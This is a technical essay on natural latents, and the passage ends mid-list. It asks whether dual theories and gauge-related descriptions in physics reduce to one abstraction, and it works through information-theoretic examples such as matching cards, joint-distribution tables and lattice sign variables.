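# Do natural latents treat dual and gauge-related descriptions as one abstraction?

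## What are natural latents, dualities and gauge redundancy?

In the philosophy of science, underdetermination occurs when two theories make the same predictions about everything observable but posit different things behind the observations. Physics seems to have real cases of this. Some pairs of theories, called duals, seem to describe different worlds but make matching predictions. Other theories contain quantities that a physicist can alter at will, by a change of gauge, without altering any prediction. Two researchers have proposed natural latents, a kind of hidden variable, as a concept that can survive such differences. If two observers make the same predictions and each has a natural latent for the same data, each can translate the other's latent into their own. Whether that guarantee covers dualities and gauge freedom depends on the exact definitions of all three concepts.

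### Underdetermination

The best-known form of the problem comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), he considered swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new theory contradicts the old one, since some statements about "electrons" are true in one and false in the other, but no observation supports one over the other. Quine did not count the new theory as a real rival, because the two differ only in terminology and swapping the words back removes the difference. His thesis was that our overall theory of the world must also have rivals with the same empirical content that no reinterpretation of predicates, "however devious", can reconcile with it.

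Quine left open whether that thesis is true. *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) has since proved it for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a computer could list. The proof holds under several competing definitions of "same empirical content" and "same theory". But it concerns sets of sentences in formal logic, and doesn't show how often working scientists will encounter such rival theories.

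In *Natural Latents* (2025), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell start from Quine's problem and contrast it with the fact that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before they hear it. Different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations, and people can interpret many of them. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a mathematical condition that guarantees one observer's concept can be expressed in terms of another's.

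### Natural latents

The condition uses two measures from information theory. The entropy H(A) of an uncertain quantity A is the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that an efficient code needs to specify A. The formula is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the probability that A has the value a. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

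The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average number of bits still needed to specify A once B is known. The roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. Knowing whether the roll is even leaves three equally likely faces, so the conditional entropy is 1.58 bits. H(A|B) is zero exactly when A is a function of B.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models contain the observables X₁ and X₂, which might be two sets of measurements, and Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of their values. They also agree on the division, that is, on which data go into X₁ and which into X₂. A latent is any variable in an agent's model that is not itself one of the observables. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents, and two conditions pick out the ones of interest:

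- Mediation: the observables are independent of one another given the latent Λ, so that P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing further about X₂ by looking at X₁.
- The redundancy condition: each observable alone determines the latent. There are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), or equivalently H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions. Suppose two envelopes each hold a card. The cards have the same colour, red or blue with equal odds, and each bears its own random digit from 0 to 9. The colour is a natural latent over the two envelopes because either envelope reveals it, and once it is known, the contents of one envelope don't help in guessing the contents of the other. If the first card's digit is added to the latent, mediation still holds but redundancy fails, because the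 second envelope leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of the enlarged latent unknown. A latent that never varies satisfies redundancy trivially but fails mediation, because it doesn't explain why the colours match.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents over the same observables are isomorphic, meaning each is a deterministic function of the other. Alice's and Bob's latents can therefore differ only in their labels, such as red and blue for Alice and 0 and 1 for Bob. An exact natural latent exists only when the observables share some feature that each of them determines with certainty, and are independent given that feature. This is rare outside made-up examples. Most interesting cases are approximate, with H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) small instead of zero.

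Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die of unknown bias. Given the bias, the rolls are independent, so the bias mediates between them however they are grouped. The redundancy condition is harder to meet. Wentworth and Lorell first treat 1,000 single rolls as the observables and note that any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of the bias. This is a looser form of the condition, since one roll reveals almost nothing about the bias. Their proven bound on the error also grows with the number of observables, so they expect a much better bound from treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the second 500 as X₂. For a roughly fair die, 500 rolls estimate the chance of each face with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the two batches give nearly the same estimate. The batches share the bias only to limited precision, because no finite number of rolls determines it exactly.

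Another example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, when the observer does not know it in advance. The observables are the detailed molecular states of separated chunks of the gas, each much smaller than the container but still containing a great many molecules. Any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the redundancy condition holds approximately. Molecular motion is chaotic, so chunks that are not too close together are nearly independent once the temperature is known, which is the mediation condition. The velocity of a particular molecule in one chunk is not part of the natural latent, because no other chunk contains information about it.

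### Gauge redundancy

An observer could at least measure that molecule's velocity by going to the right chunk. Electromagnetism contains a quantity whose value no measurement anywhere can fix. A charged particle responds to the electric field E and the magnetic field B, but physicists usually calculate both from two further quantities, the scalar potential φ and the vector potential A:

B = ∇ × A,  E = −∇φ − ∂A/∂t.

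Here ∇φ, the gradient of φ, gives the direction and rate of φ's steepest increase, and ∇ × A, the curl of A, measures how strongly A circulates around each point. For any smooth function α of position and time, replacing A by A + ∇α and φ by φ − ∂α/∂t leaves both B and E unchanged. B stays the same because the curl of a gradient is always zero, and E stays the same because the two changes cancel in its formula.

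For example, the vector potentials (−by, 0, 0) and (0, bx, 0) both produce a uniform magnetic field of strength b along the z-axis. The first points along the x-axis and grows with y, while the second points along the y-axis and grows with x. They give the same field because their difference, (by, bx, 0), is the gradient of bxy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) describes an early example of this freedom, an experiment in which Michael Faraday charged the outside of a hollow metal vessel. The electric potential of everything inside rises and falls with the charge on the vessel, but the bodies themselves are unaffected. James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the mathematical theory of electromagnetism, concluded that there was no reason to think the potential represented a physical state.

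Replacing one set of potentials with another in this way is a gauge transformation, and the set of all configurations that gauge transformations connect is a gauge orbit. A quantity is gauge-invariant if it has the same value across the orbit, as the magnetic field at a point does, and gauge-variant if it changes, as the vector potential at a point does. Gauge fixing means imposing an extra condition to select a representative from each orbit. A common choice is the Coulomb condition, ∇ · A = 0, which means that the vector potential has no sources or sinks. Both potentials for the uniform field satisfy it, so a physicist needs a further requirement to select one of them, for instance on how the potential behaves at the boundary.

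Different ways of fixing the gauge can look like different accounts of nature. Maxwell adopted the Coulomb condition on physical grounds. Under this condition, the scalar potential at any moment depends on the positions of every charge in the universe at that same moment, as if influence travelled instantaneously. George FitzGerald proposed replacing it with what is now called the Lorenz condition, under which waves in the potentials travel at the speed of light. Followers of Maxwell and FitzGerald would have disagreed about whether anything acts instantly at a distance, and no experiment could have settled the question, because any potential that satisfies one condition is gauge-equivalent to potentials that do not.

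Gauge redundancy is the view that all the configurations on an orbit represent one physical situation. In *Gauge Theory and the Geometrization of Physics*, Gomes describes this as using a "descriptively redundant language" for nature. Some philosophers disagree and read the potential as a real feature of the world. In *Symmetry and Superfluous Structure*, Ismael gives the usual argument for redundancy, which is that if a symmetry of the laws maps each solution to one that no observation could distinguish from it, we have no justification for treating the two as different situations. Ismael adds that the mathematics alone cannot justify this step, because merging all solutions connected by any symmetry of the laws, in the broadest sense of symmetry, would leave every theory with a single solution. The standard for what counts as an observable difference has to come from outside the formalism,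 and in Wentworth and Lorell's setting it comes from the agents' choice of observables.

That choice needs care even in electromagnetism, because the local values of E and B are not the only gauge-invariant quantities. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted that charged quantum particles passing on either side of a shielded coil would form an interference pattern that shifts with the current in the coil, even though the field is zero everywhere the particles go. Outside the coil, different currents give potentials that have the same fields but lie on different gauge orbits. These potentials assign different phase factors to a loop around the coil, and gauge transformations don't change those factors. The local fields in a region therefore don't determine every observable there.

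### Duality

A gauge transformation relates configurations within one theory, whereas a duality relates whole theories. In the 1920s, Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, which used tables of numbers, competed with Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics as an account of quantum phenomena. In 1932 John von Neumann showed that they were two presentations of the same content. *Dualities in Physics*, by Sebastian De Haro and Cinti, uses this example to introduce a general definition of duality that De Haro developed with Jeremy Butterfield.

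On this definition, a physical theory consists of a set of states, a set of quantities that have values on those states, and a dynamics that governs how the states change. A duality is an isomorphism between two such theories. It pairs each state of one theory with exactly one state of the other, and does the same for the quantities. Translating a state and then evolving it must give the same result as evolving it and then translating it. Each quantity must also have the same value on a state as the matching quantity has on the matching state.

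De Haro and Cinti call the two dual theories models, and reserve the word "theory" for the structure the two models share, a common core that both realise. Each model adds structure of its own, which is why duals look so different. In some cases both models are versions of one familiar theory in different regimes, such as a model of a magnet at high and low temperature.

Their simplest field-theory example is electromagnetism in empty space. Maxwell's equations without charges are

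∇ · E = 0,  ∇ × E + ∂B/∂t = 0,
∇ · B = 0,  ∇ × B − (1/c²) ∂E/∂t = 0,

where c is the speed of light. Let the new electric field be E′ = cB and the new magnetic field B′ = −E/c. Putting these into the second equation gives c times the fourth, which is zero, and the others go through in the same way. The energy of the field comes out the same too. The common core is a theory of the single complex vector field E/c + iB, and the duality map multiplies it by −i, a quarter-turn in the complex plane. What each model adds is a decision about which direction in that plane to call "electric". The correspondence depends on the absence of charges. Once there are electric charges, it survives only if there are magnetic charges as well, and nobody has observed any.

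A beam of light shows how this differs from a change of gauge. If the beam travels along the z-axis with its electric field along the x-axis and its magnetic field along the y-axis, the duality map turns it into a beam in the same direction with its electric field along the y-axis. A polarising filter would tell the two beams apart. They match only if the quantities are translated along with the states, so that the electric field in one model is compared with c times the magnetic field in the other. A gauge transformation requires no such translation because it leaves the value of every observable unchanged. Philosophers disagree about when two duals describe the same world, and De Haro and Cinti hold that the isomorphism alone does not settle the matter.

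### Three questions about translation

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss gauge freedom or duality, so we have to work out from the definitions how their theorem bears on either. Suppose Alice and Bob use two dual models, or work in two different gauges. Are their natural latents isomorphic, so that the two descriptions count as one under the theorem? If Alice's model includes a vector potential in a particular gauge, does the redundancy condition exclude the gauge-variant part, as it excludes the digit on the card? The theorem also assumes a shared division of the data and concerns one latent at a time, while a duality has to match every state, every quantity and the laws that connect them. Where does the correspondence fail because of this difference?

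## What does the uniqueness theorem prove that two agents share?

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a latent, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, that explains why X₁ and X₂ are correlated, perhaps in quite different terms. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λᴬ is guaranteed to be a function of any such Λᴮ exactly when Λᴬ is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could then work out the value of Λᴬ. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are isomorphic.

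### The setup

As before, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on the division, but they can disagree about any other data. The theorem also assumes that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, since a latent that left X₁ and X₂ dependent would leave part of their correlation unexplained.

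Λᴬ appears only in Alice's model and Λᴮ only in Bob's. No joint distribution covers both, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for one to be a function of the other. The redundancy condition solves this problem. If Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), Bob can add f₁(X₁) to his model, which already contains X₁. He agrees with Alice on the joint distribution of the observables, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal with probability 1 in his model too.

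An earlier version of the theorem, in Wentworth's *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, used stochastic natural latents, which can contain noise that the data do not determine. It therefore also assumed that the agents' latents are independent given the data, an assumption the deterministic version doesn't need.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The whole result follows from one lemma. If Λ is any mediator and R is any variable that meets the redundancy condition, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), then R is a function of Λ. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains this by comparing Λ to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. If information can pass between them only through the pipe, any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

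Wentworth and Lorell prove the lemma with diagrams that also keep track of approximation errors. For exact latents with discrete values, a few lines of probability are enough:

1. Choose any value λ that Λ takes with positive probability. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ = λ.
2. Functions of independent variables are themselves independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given Λ = λ.
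3. Choose any value r of R, and let p be the probability that R = r given Λ = λ. Since R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), p is the probability that both of them equal r. By independence, that probability is p · p. So p = p².
4. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. Every value of R therefore has probability 0 or 1 given Λ = λ, and because the probabilities add up to 1, exactly one value has probability 1.
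5. Call that value g(λ). Then R = g(Λ) with probability 1, which means H(R|Λ) = 0.

In the earlier example, the cards in the two envelopes always match in colour. Suppose Bob thinks that both cards came from one of two decks, and that nine in ten cards in the first deck are red. His hypothesis cannot account for the match. If both cards came from the first deck and always match, they are both red with probability 0.9, but independence would require 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The deck mediates only if all its cards have the same colour, and in that case the deck determines the colour. This argument does not require anyone to see the decks.

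### Smallest mediator, largest redundant variable

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the lemma applies to it in two ways. First, let Λ be a natural latent and M any other mediator. Since Λ is redundant, M determines Λ. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information.

Because Λ is a mediator, it determines any other redundant variable R, meaning any other variable that can be read off from each observable separately. A natural latent is therefore also the largest redundant variable. In the envelope example, a constant is the only redundant variable that carries less information than the colour. If the cards came in four colours, "red or not red" would be another, and the exact colour would determine it.

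If Λᴬ and Λᴮ are both natural latents, each therefore determines the other, which is the uniqueness theorem.

### When only Alice's latent is natural

Isomorphism requires both latents to be natural. If only Alice's is natural, the translation works in only one direction. Suppose her latent is the colour of the cards, and Bob's is the colour together with the digit on the first card. Bob's latent mediates because it fixes everything in the first envelope, leaving nothing there that could vary with the contents of the second. Bob can get Alice's latent from his by ignoring the digit, but Alice would have to open the first envelope and read the digit to get his.

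Mediation requires a latent to contain enough information, but it doesn't limit what else the latent can contain. The latent can even include information that can't be learned from all the data. Suppose Bob's latent consists of the colour and the name of the factory that made the envelopes, and the factory has no connection with their contents. This latent still mediates, but Alice could open both envelopes and learn nothing about the factory.

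The one-way guarantee is enough for some purposes. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check whether their concepts will survive a change of theory, as Newtonian concepts had to reappear in general relativity in the appropriate limit. If an older theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and has a natural latent over them, that latent will be a function of the latents in any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are related. The later theory may also contain much more, so finding a concept from one theory in another is weak evidence that the two theories are equivalent.

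### Why no weaker condition is enough

The converse half of the theorem shows that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Her latent must be a function of any mediator Bob might choose, and X₁ itself is a mediator. Once X₁ is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it is trivially independent of X₂. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

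The argument assumes that Alice's latent mediates between the observed variables. Without that assumption, she could choose a constant, which is a function of any variable but explains none of the dependence between the observed ones.

Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. The converse implies that, for these pairs, whatever explanation of the correlation Alice uses, she cannot be sure of finding it in Bob's model. Bob may happen to use a latent that determines hers, but their agreement on the data does not guarantee it.

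### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists if and only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell call the relation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) a deterministic constraint.

The following joint distribution, from the page *Gács-Körner Common Information* in the documentation for the dit software package, meets this condition. Each entry is the probability of one combination of values.

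| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 0** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 2** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The documentation describes a game for two players who cannot communicate. One sees X₁ and the other sees X₂, and they must always write down the same symbol while making it as informative as possible. A player who sees a 0 can't tell whether the other has a 0 or a 1, so the players must use the same symbol for both values. They can use separate symbols for 2 and 3. The symbol then identifies one of the table's three blocks, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

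The block label is redundant because either observable alone determines it. It is also a mediator, because once the block is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In the large block all four combinations are equally likely, and each of the other blocks has only one combination. The block label is therefore a natural latent.

The same method works for any table with finitely many values. In *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, Yu and Tan (2022) draw a point for every value of X₁ and every value of X₂, and connect two points if those values can occur together. Any variable that both players can compute must have the same value at both ends of each connection, and so throughout each connected group of points. The name of the group is therefore the largest redundant variable. A natural latent has to be the largest redundant variable, so the name of the group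 is the only candidate up to relabelling, and we only need to check whether it mediates.

It can fail that check. Suppose the four probabilities of 1/8 in the table become 3/16 where X₁ = X₂ and 1/16 where they differ. The row and column totals don't change, and each observable still determines the block. But inside the large block, X₁ and X₂ now match with probability 3/4, so the block label no longer accounts for all of the dependence between them. There is no other candidate, so this distribution has no natural latent.

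*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) gives another test. It merges any values of X₁ that lead to the same predictions about X₂, then does the same for X₂. An exact natural latent exists if and only if each merged variable determines the other. In the original table, the values 0 and 1 merge for both observables, leaving three rows and three columns that match one to one. With the altered probabilities, 0 and 1 lead to different predictions and stay separate, and X₁ = 0 still leaves X₂ uncertain.

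If every combination of values has positive probability, the whole table is a single block and the largest redundant variable is a constant. Any correlation then rules out an exact natural latent. *Approximate Natural Latents have Exact Prices* points out that a one per cent chance of error in copying a shared bit is enough to rule one out.

With more than two observables, a latent can also fail to be natural because different groups of observables share different things. For example, three envelopes might hold cards of the same colour, with the first two cards also sharing a random digit. The colour alone doesn't mediate, because the first two cards still share the digit once the colour is known. Colour and digit together mediate, but the digit can't be recovered from the third envelope. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles such cases by assigning separate latents to different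 groups of observables, here the colour to all three envelopes and the digit to the first two.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. When Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations, their latents for the colour are isomorphic, but their latents for the digit might not be. For example, Bob could record the digit unchanged for red cards and shifted by one for blue cards, so Alice would also need to know the colour to recover the digit from Bob's latent. Agreement holds for each latent taken together with the latents that cover larger groups.

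### Two older measures of common information

Information theorists worked on closely related questions long before anyone used the term "natural latent". The usual measure of how much two variables have to do with each other is their mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), the average number of bits that knowing B saves in specifying A. It is only a quantity, though, and there may be no variable that carries exactly the shared bits. In the 1970s, two definitions of common information tried to identify such a variable:

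- Péter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest variable that can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Their measure is its entropy.
- Aaron Wyner looked for the smallest variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. His measure is the amount of information that this variable carries about the pair, I(X₁,X₂;Λ).

In the terms used here, Gács and Körner measured the largest redundant variable, and Wyner measured the smallest mediator. Yu and Tan prove that the mutual information is at least the Gács–Körner measure and at most Wyner's. They also prove that all three are equal exactly when the observables are independent given the Gács–Körner variable, which is the condition for an exact natural latent to exist.

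One part of the proof is short. If U is the largest redundant variable, then

I(X₁;X₂) = H(U) + I(X₁;X₂|U).

The last term is the dependence that remains once U is given. It is zero exactly when U mediates, and then the mutual information equals H(U), the Gács–Körner measure. Wyner's measure also equals H(U) in that case, because U is the smallest mediator.

The two versions of the table illustrate both possibilities:

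| | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large block: four probabilities of 1/8 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Large block: 3/16 and 1/16 | 1.5 bits | 1.59 bits | 1.80 bits |

With the altered probabilities, the smallest mediator consists of the block label and, for the large block, a hidden fair bit. X₁ and X₂ behave like separate noisy copies of that bit, each wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The hidden bit carries 0.61 bits of information about the pair, and the large block occurs half the time, so the hidden bit adds about 0.30 bits to the block label's 1.5 bits. Neither observable reveals the hidden bit with certainty, so this mediator isn't redundant.

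Cryptographers already had a name for the natural latent condition. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, say that a variable "perfectly resolves" a pair if it makes them independent and each of them determines it. They were studying how two people can generate correlated random outputs without either learning more about the other's output than their own output implies. According to Wang and colleagues, two people who have nothing but an ordinary communication channel can do this only when the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures coincide. In that case, the two people can choose a block openly, and each can then privately draw a value within it.

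Wang and colleagues include the conditions for a stochastic natural latent in a list of equivalent conditions, so an exact stochastic natural latent exists only if a deterministic one does too. But the stochastic kind isn't unique. Alice could add a private coin toss to the block label and Bob could add a different one. Both would still have stochastic natural latents, but neither could recover the result of the other's toss.

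The mathematics of the exact case is therefore older than Wentworth and Lorell's paper. They added the question of translation between agents, a proof that only natural latents guarantee such translation, and error bounds for approximate cases.

### The same events in the shared data

An event is a set of possible outcomes, such as "X₁ and X₂ are both 0 or 1" or "both are 2". A natural latent divides the outcomes of the agreed data into events of this kind, one for each value of the latent. Uniqueness means that any other natural latent must divide them in the same way, except perhaps for outcomes with probability zero.

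Claude Shannon proposed treating variables that determine each other as a single "information element". Banerjee (2015) explains in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* that each element corresponds to one way of partitioning the possible outcomes. In Shannon's terms, Alice's and Bob's natural latents are one element with two sets of labels. If the partition has three blocks, Alice might call them "low", "middle" and "high", while Bob calls them 7, 12 and −3. Alice's "low" and Bob's 7 then stand for the same event.

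The theorem requires nothing else of the two latents. Alice might believe that a field puts the observables into the same block, while Bob believes a collision between particles does. If the state of her field and the outcome of his collision sort the data in the same way, their latents are isomorphic. Translating between the latents also may not preserve the order of the labels or any arithmetic relations between them.

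### Does the agreement on observables do all the work?

One objection to this description is that underdetermination disappears only because the theorem's premise rules it out. A natural latent is a function of the observables, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observables, so it would be no surprise that they also agree about the natural latent.

Quine's problem also starts from the premise that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If their predictions differed, they could run an experiment to see who was right. Wentworth and Lorell accept the sceptic's premise and ask what else must match. They also assume that the agents describe the data in the same way, since X₁ has to be the same variable for both. Quine's notion of empirical equivalence similarly relies on a shared set of observation sentences.

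Agreement on the observables also doesn't produce a translation by itself. In the version of the table with no natural latent, Alice could take X₁ as her latent and Bob could take X₂. They agree on every probability and both latents mediate, but when Alice's latent is 0, she still needs 0.81 bits on average to specify Bob's. Each latent determines the block, but the block doesn't explain all of the correlation. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the same point about people and neural networks. A network could generate text with much the same statistics as human writing while having a completely different internal ontology, perhaps one with no faithful mapping to ours.

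The premise limits where the theorem applies. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that two agents rarely have the same data. More often their data partly overlap, and one agent may lack any latent for what only the other has seen. The theorem covers the overlap but not how to communicate the rest. This limit matters less for rival physical theories, because underdetermination concerns theories that agree about all possible observations.

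The objection is strongest against the isomorphism of two natural latents. Both latents are functions of data the agents already agree on, so the result is just that the data have only one largest redundant variable that also mediates. Quine's problem concerned unobservable things such as electrons, but each observable reveals the latent, so the latent is not unobservable in that sense.

The lemma also applies when no observation could reveal Bob's latent. In the envelope example, the decks would have to determine the colour even if they stayed hidden forever. Any hidden state that fully explains the correlation between X₁ and X₂ must fix every feature that each of them reveals. Two theories that agree on the observables can still give incompatible accounts of what lies behind the data, but both accounts must contain the natural latent, if there is one.

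But the lemma does not constrain what else the hidden states contain. Suppose Alice's theory attributes the colour of the cards to one factory and Bob's attributes it to another. Both latents determine the colour, but the theories still contradict each other about the factory. The theorem neither reconciles them nor shows that the disagreement is empty. Treating the disagreement as only a difference in description would require a separate argument that the two theories represent the same situation.

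## Do gauge-variant quantities fail the redundancy condition?

A gauge-variant quantity is like the name of the factory in the envelope example. It can be part of Alice's model, and even part of a latent that mediates, but no data reveal it. It therefore usually fails the redundancy condition, though a prior that favours one gauge can hide the failure, and a shared physical reference can make the quantity observable. The inequality and the examples with signs below are deductions from Wentworth and Lorell's definitions.

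### The orbit inequality

Let A be the full configuration in Alice's model, such as the electromagnetic potentials throughout a region, and let O be the gauge orbit that A lies on. Suppose the observables depend on A only through O. Once Alice knows O, also learning A would not change the probabilities she assigns to X₁ and X₂, which is what gauge redundancy means for an agent who makes probabilistic predictions.

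Now let q be any quantity that Alice can calculate from A. To keep the entropies finite, let q have finitely many possible values. For each observable,

H(q|Xᵢ) ≥ H(q|Xᵢ, O) = H(q|O).

The first step holds because extra information never increases entropy on average, so Alice is at least as uncertain about q when she knows only Xᵢ as when she also knows the orbit. The second step holds because Xᵢ depends on A only through O, so once she knows the orbit, Xᵢ gives her no further information about where A lies on it.

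The redundancy condition requires H(q|Xᵢ) = 0, which is possible only if H(q|O) = 0. So q must have the same value everywhere on an orbit, except perhaps for configurations with probability zero.

The size of the failure has two parts:

H(q|Xᵢ) = H(q|O) + I(q;O|Xᵢ).

The second term is the uncertainty about q that Alice could remove by learning which orbit A is on. A better instrument can reduce this term, but not the first. Even if she has all the data, her uncertainty H(q|X₁, X₂) is still at least H(q|O). In the envelope example, by contrast, Alice can learn the digit on the first card by opening the right envelope.

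The converse of the result is false. A gauge-invariant quantity can still fail the redundancy condition, for instance if only one of the observables records it.

### Two hidden signs

Suppose a model contains two hidden signs, s₁ and s₂, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The gauge transformation flips both signs at once, so (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) form one orbit, and (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) form the other. Two observables, X₁ and X₂, both equal the product s₁s₂, which the joint flip doesn't change.

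The product of the signs is a natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. It can be determined from either observable, and it determines both of them. The sign s₁ fails the redundancy condition by 1 bit. If X₁ shows a product of +1, the signs are equally likely to be both positive or both negative, and observing X₂ as well doesn't change those odds.

The pair (s₁, s₂) mediates, because it determines both observables. But it isn't natural, since either observable leaves 1 bit of it unknown. If Alice's latent is the product and Bob's is the pair, Bob can multiply his two signs to get Alice's latent. She can't recover his signs from the product or from any of the data.

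| Latent | Does it mediate? | Bits unknown given one observable |
|---|---|---|
| Product s₁s₂ | Yes | 0 |
| s₁ alone | No | 1 |
| Pair (s₁, s₂) | Yes | 1 |

This is a very small lattice gauge theory. As Rovelli (2020) describes in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, spacetime in such theories consists of discrete cells, and a variable links each pair of neighbouring cells. A gauge transformation at one cell changes all the links that touch it, and the invariant quantities are products of the links around closed loops. If s₁ and s₂ are two separate links between the same two cells, a transformation at either cell flips the sign of both. Their product is the loop variable, a two-valued counterpart of the phase factor around the coil in the Aharonov–Bohm effect.

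The unobservable part grows quickly with the size of the lattice. Suppose a lattice has 100 connected cells and every link is a sign. Each cell can be transformed or left alone, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ choices. Transforming every cell flips each link twice and so changes nothing, which means that two choices that differ at every cell have the same effect, and each orbit has 2⁹⁹ members. If these are equally likely, the full set of signs misses the redundancy condition by at least 99 bits.

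### Gauge-fixed variables

Physicists often work in a chosen gauge, and their results don't seem to have this problem. Suppose Alice adopts the rule that s₁ must be +1. If the configuration is (−1, +1), she flips both signs to get (+1, −1) and reports the second sign, −1. Under this rule, the second sign always equals the original product s₁s₂, so it passes both conditions and is a natural latent.

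Alice's report is an invariant quantity in another notation. A complete gauge-fixing rule selects one member of each orbit, so anything she calculates from that member is a function of the orbit. Bob might instead require s₂ to be −1 and report the first sign, which is then −s₁s₂. His latent is always the negative of Alice's, so the two are isomorphic, and changing the sign translates one into the other.

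Alice and Bob could miss this correspondence if they compared variables by name. Under Alice's rule the first sign is always +1, so it carries no information, while under Bob's rule it carries the whole natural latent. If they compared their values of "the first sign", they would wrongly conclude that their models disagree. *New Gauge Invariant Formulation of the Chern-Simons Gauge Theory* makes a similar point about a field theory. The quantities in its formulation are gauge-invariant once a gauge is chosen, but their functional form may differ between gauges.

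The rule must also be complete, and the Coulomb condition alone is not. Both potentials given earlier for a uniform magnetic field satisfy it, but at the point x = 0, y = 1 the x-component is −b for the first and zero for the second. "The x-component of the potential in the Coulomb gauge" is therefore still gauge-variant.

### A prior that favours one gauge

The inequality compares q with the orbit under Alice's own probabilities, which include a prior over gauges. Suppose she thinks s₁ is +1 with probability 0.99, whatever the product is. Each observable then leaves only 0.08 bits of s₁ unknown, compared with 1 bit under the even prior. So s₁ is nearly redundant, but only trivially, because it hardly varies.

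s₂ now equals the product 99 per cent of the time, so each observable again leaves only 0.08 bits of it unknown. It also nearly mediates between the observables, because they share only 0.08 bits of dependence once s₂ is known. In Alice's model, then, the gauge-variant quantity s₂ closely approximates a natural latent. For an agent with an even prior, s₂ fails the redundancy condition by a full bit, although the two agents make the same predictions about the data.

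No observation can show which prior is better. Data can change Alice's probabilities for which orbit the configuration lies on, but not the relative probabilities of configurations within an orbit. If her prior gives probability 1 to s₁ = +1, it has the same effect as a gauge-fixing rule, and s₂ is exactly constant on each orbit except at configurations to which she gives probability zero.

The uniqueness theorem still holds. Alice's s₂ is nearly a function of the product, and other agents can compute the product from their own mediators. But her success with s₂ is not evidence that gauge-variant quantities are real, because it comes entirely from a prior that no one can test against the data.

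Alice could avoid the problem by giving every member of an orbit the same probability. That works for the two signs but not for electromagnetism, where a gauge transformation can shift a potential by any real number. No probability distribution spreads evenly over all the real numbers, so any prior over the potentials must favour some gauges. She can still avoid arbitrarily favouring a gauge by assigning probabilities only to orbits.

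### Shared reference frames

The other premise is that the observables depend only on the orbit. Voltage measurements satisfy this premise, even though the electric potential of a wire changes under a gauge transformation. When two engineers both measure a wire at 5 volts, they are measuring the difference in potential between the wire and the ground, which stays the same if both potentials rise by the same amount.

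In the two-sign example, a reference sign r serves as the ground. Suppose the gauge transformation flips s₁, s₂ and r together, and r is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The product rs₁ is then invariant, and an instrument that contains r can record it. If an agent sets r to +1 by convention, the reading looks like a direct measurement of s₁.

How much this adds to the natural latent depends on who has the reference:

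- If both observables record s₁s₂ and rs₁, using the same r, both products belong to the natural latent. Its entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.
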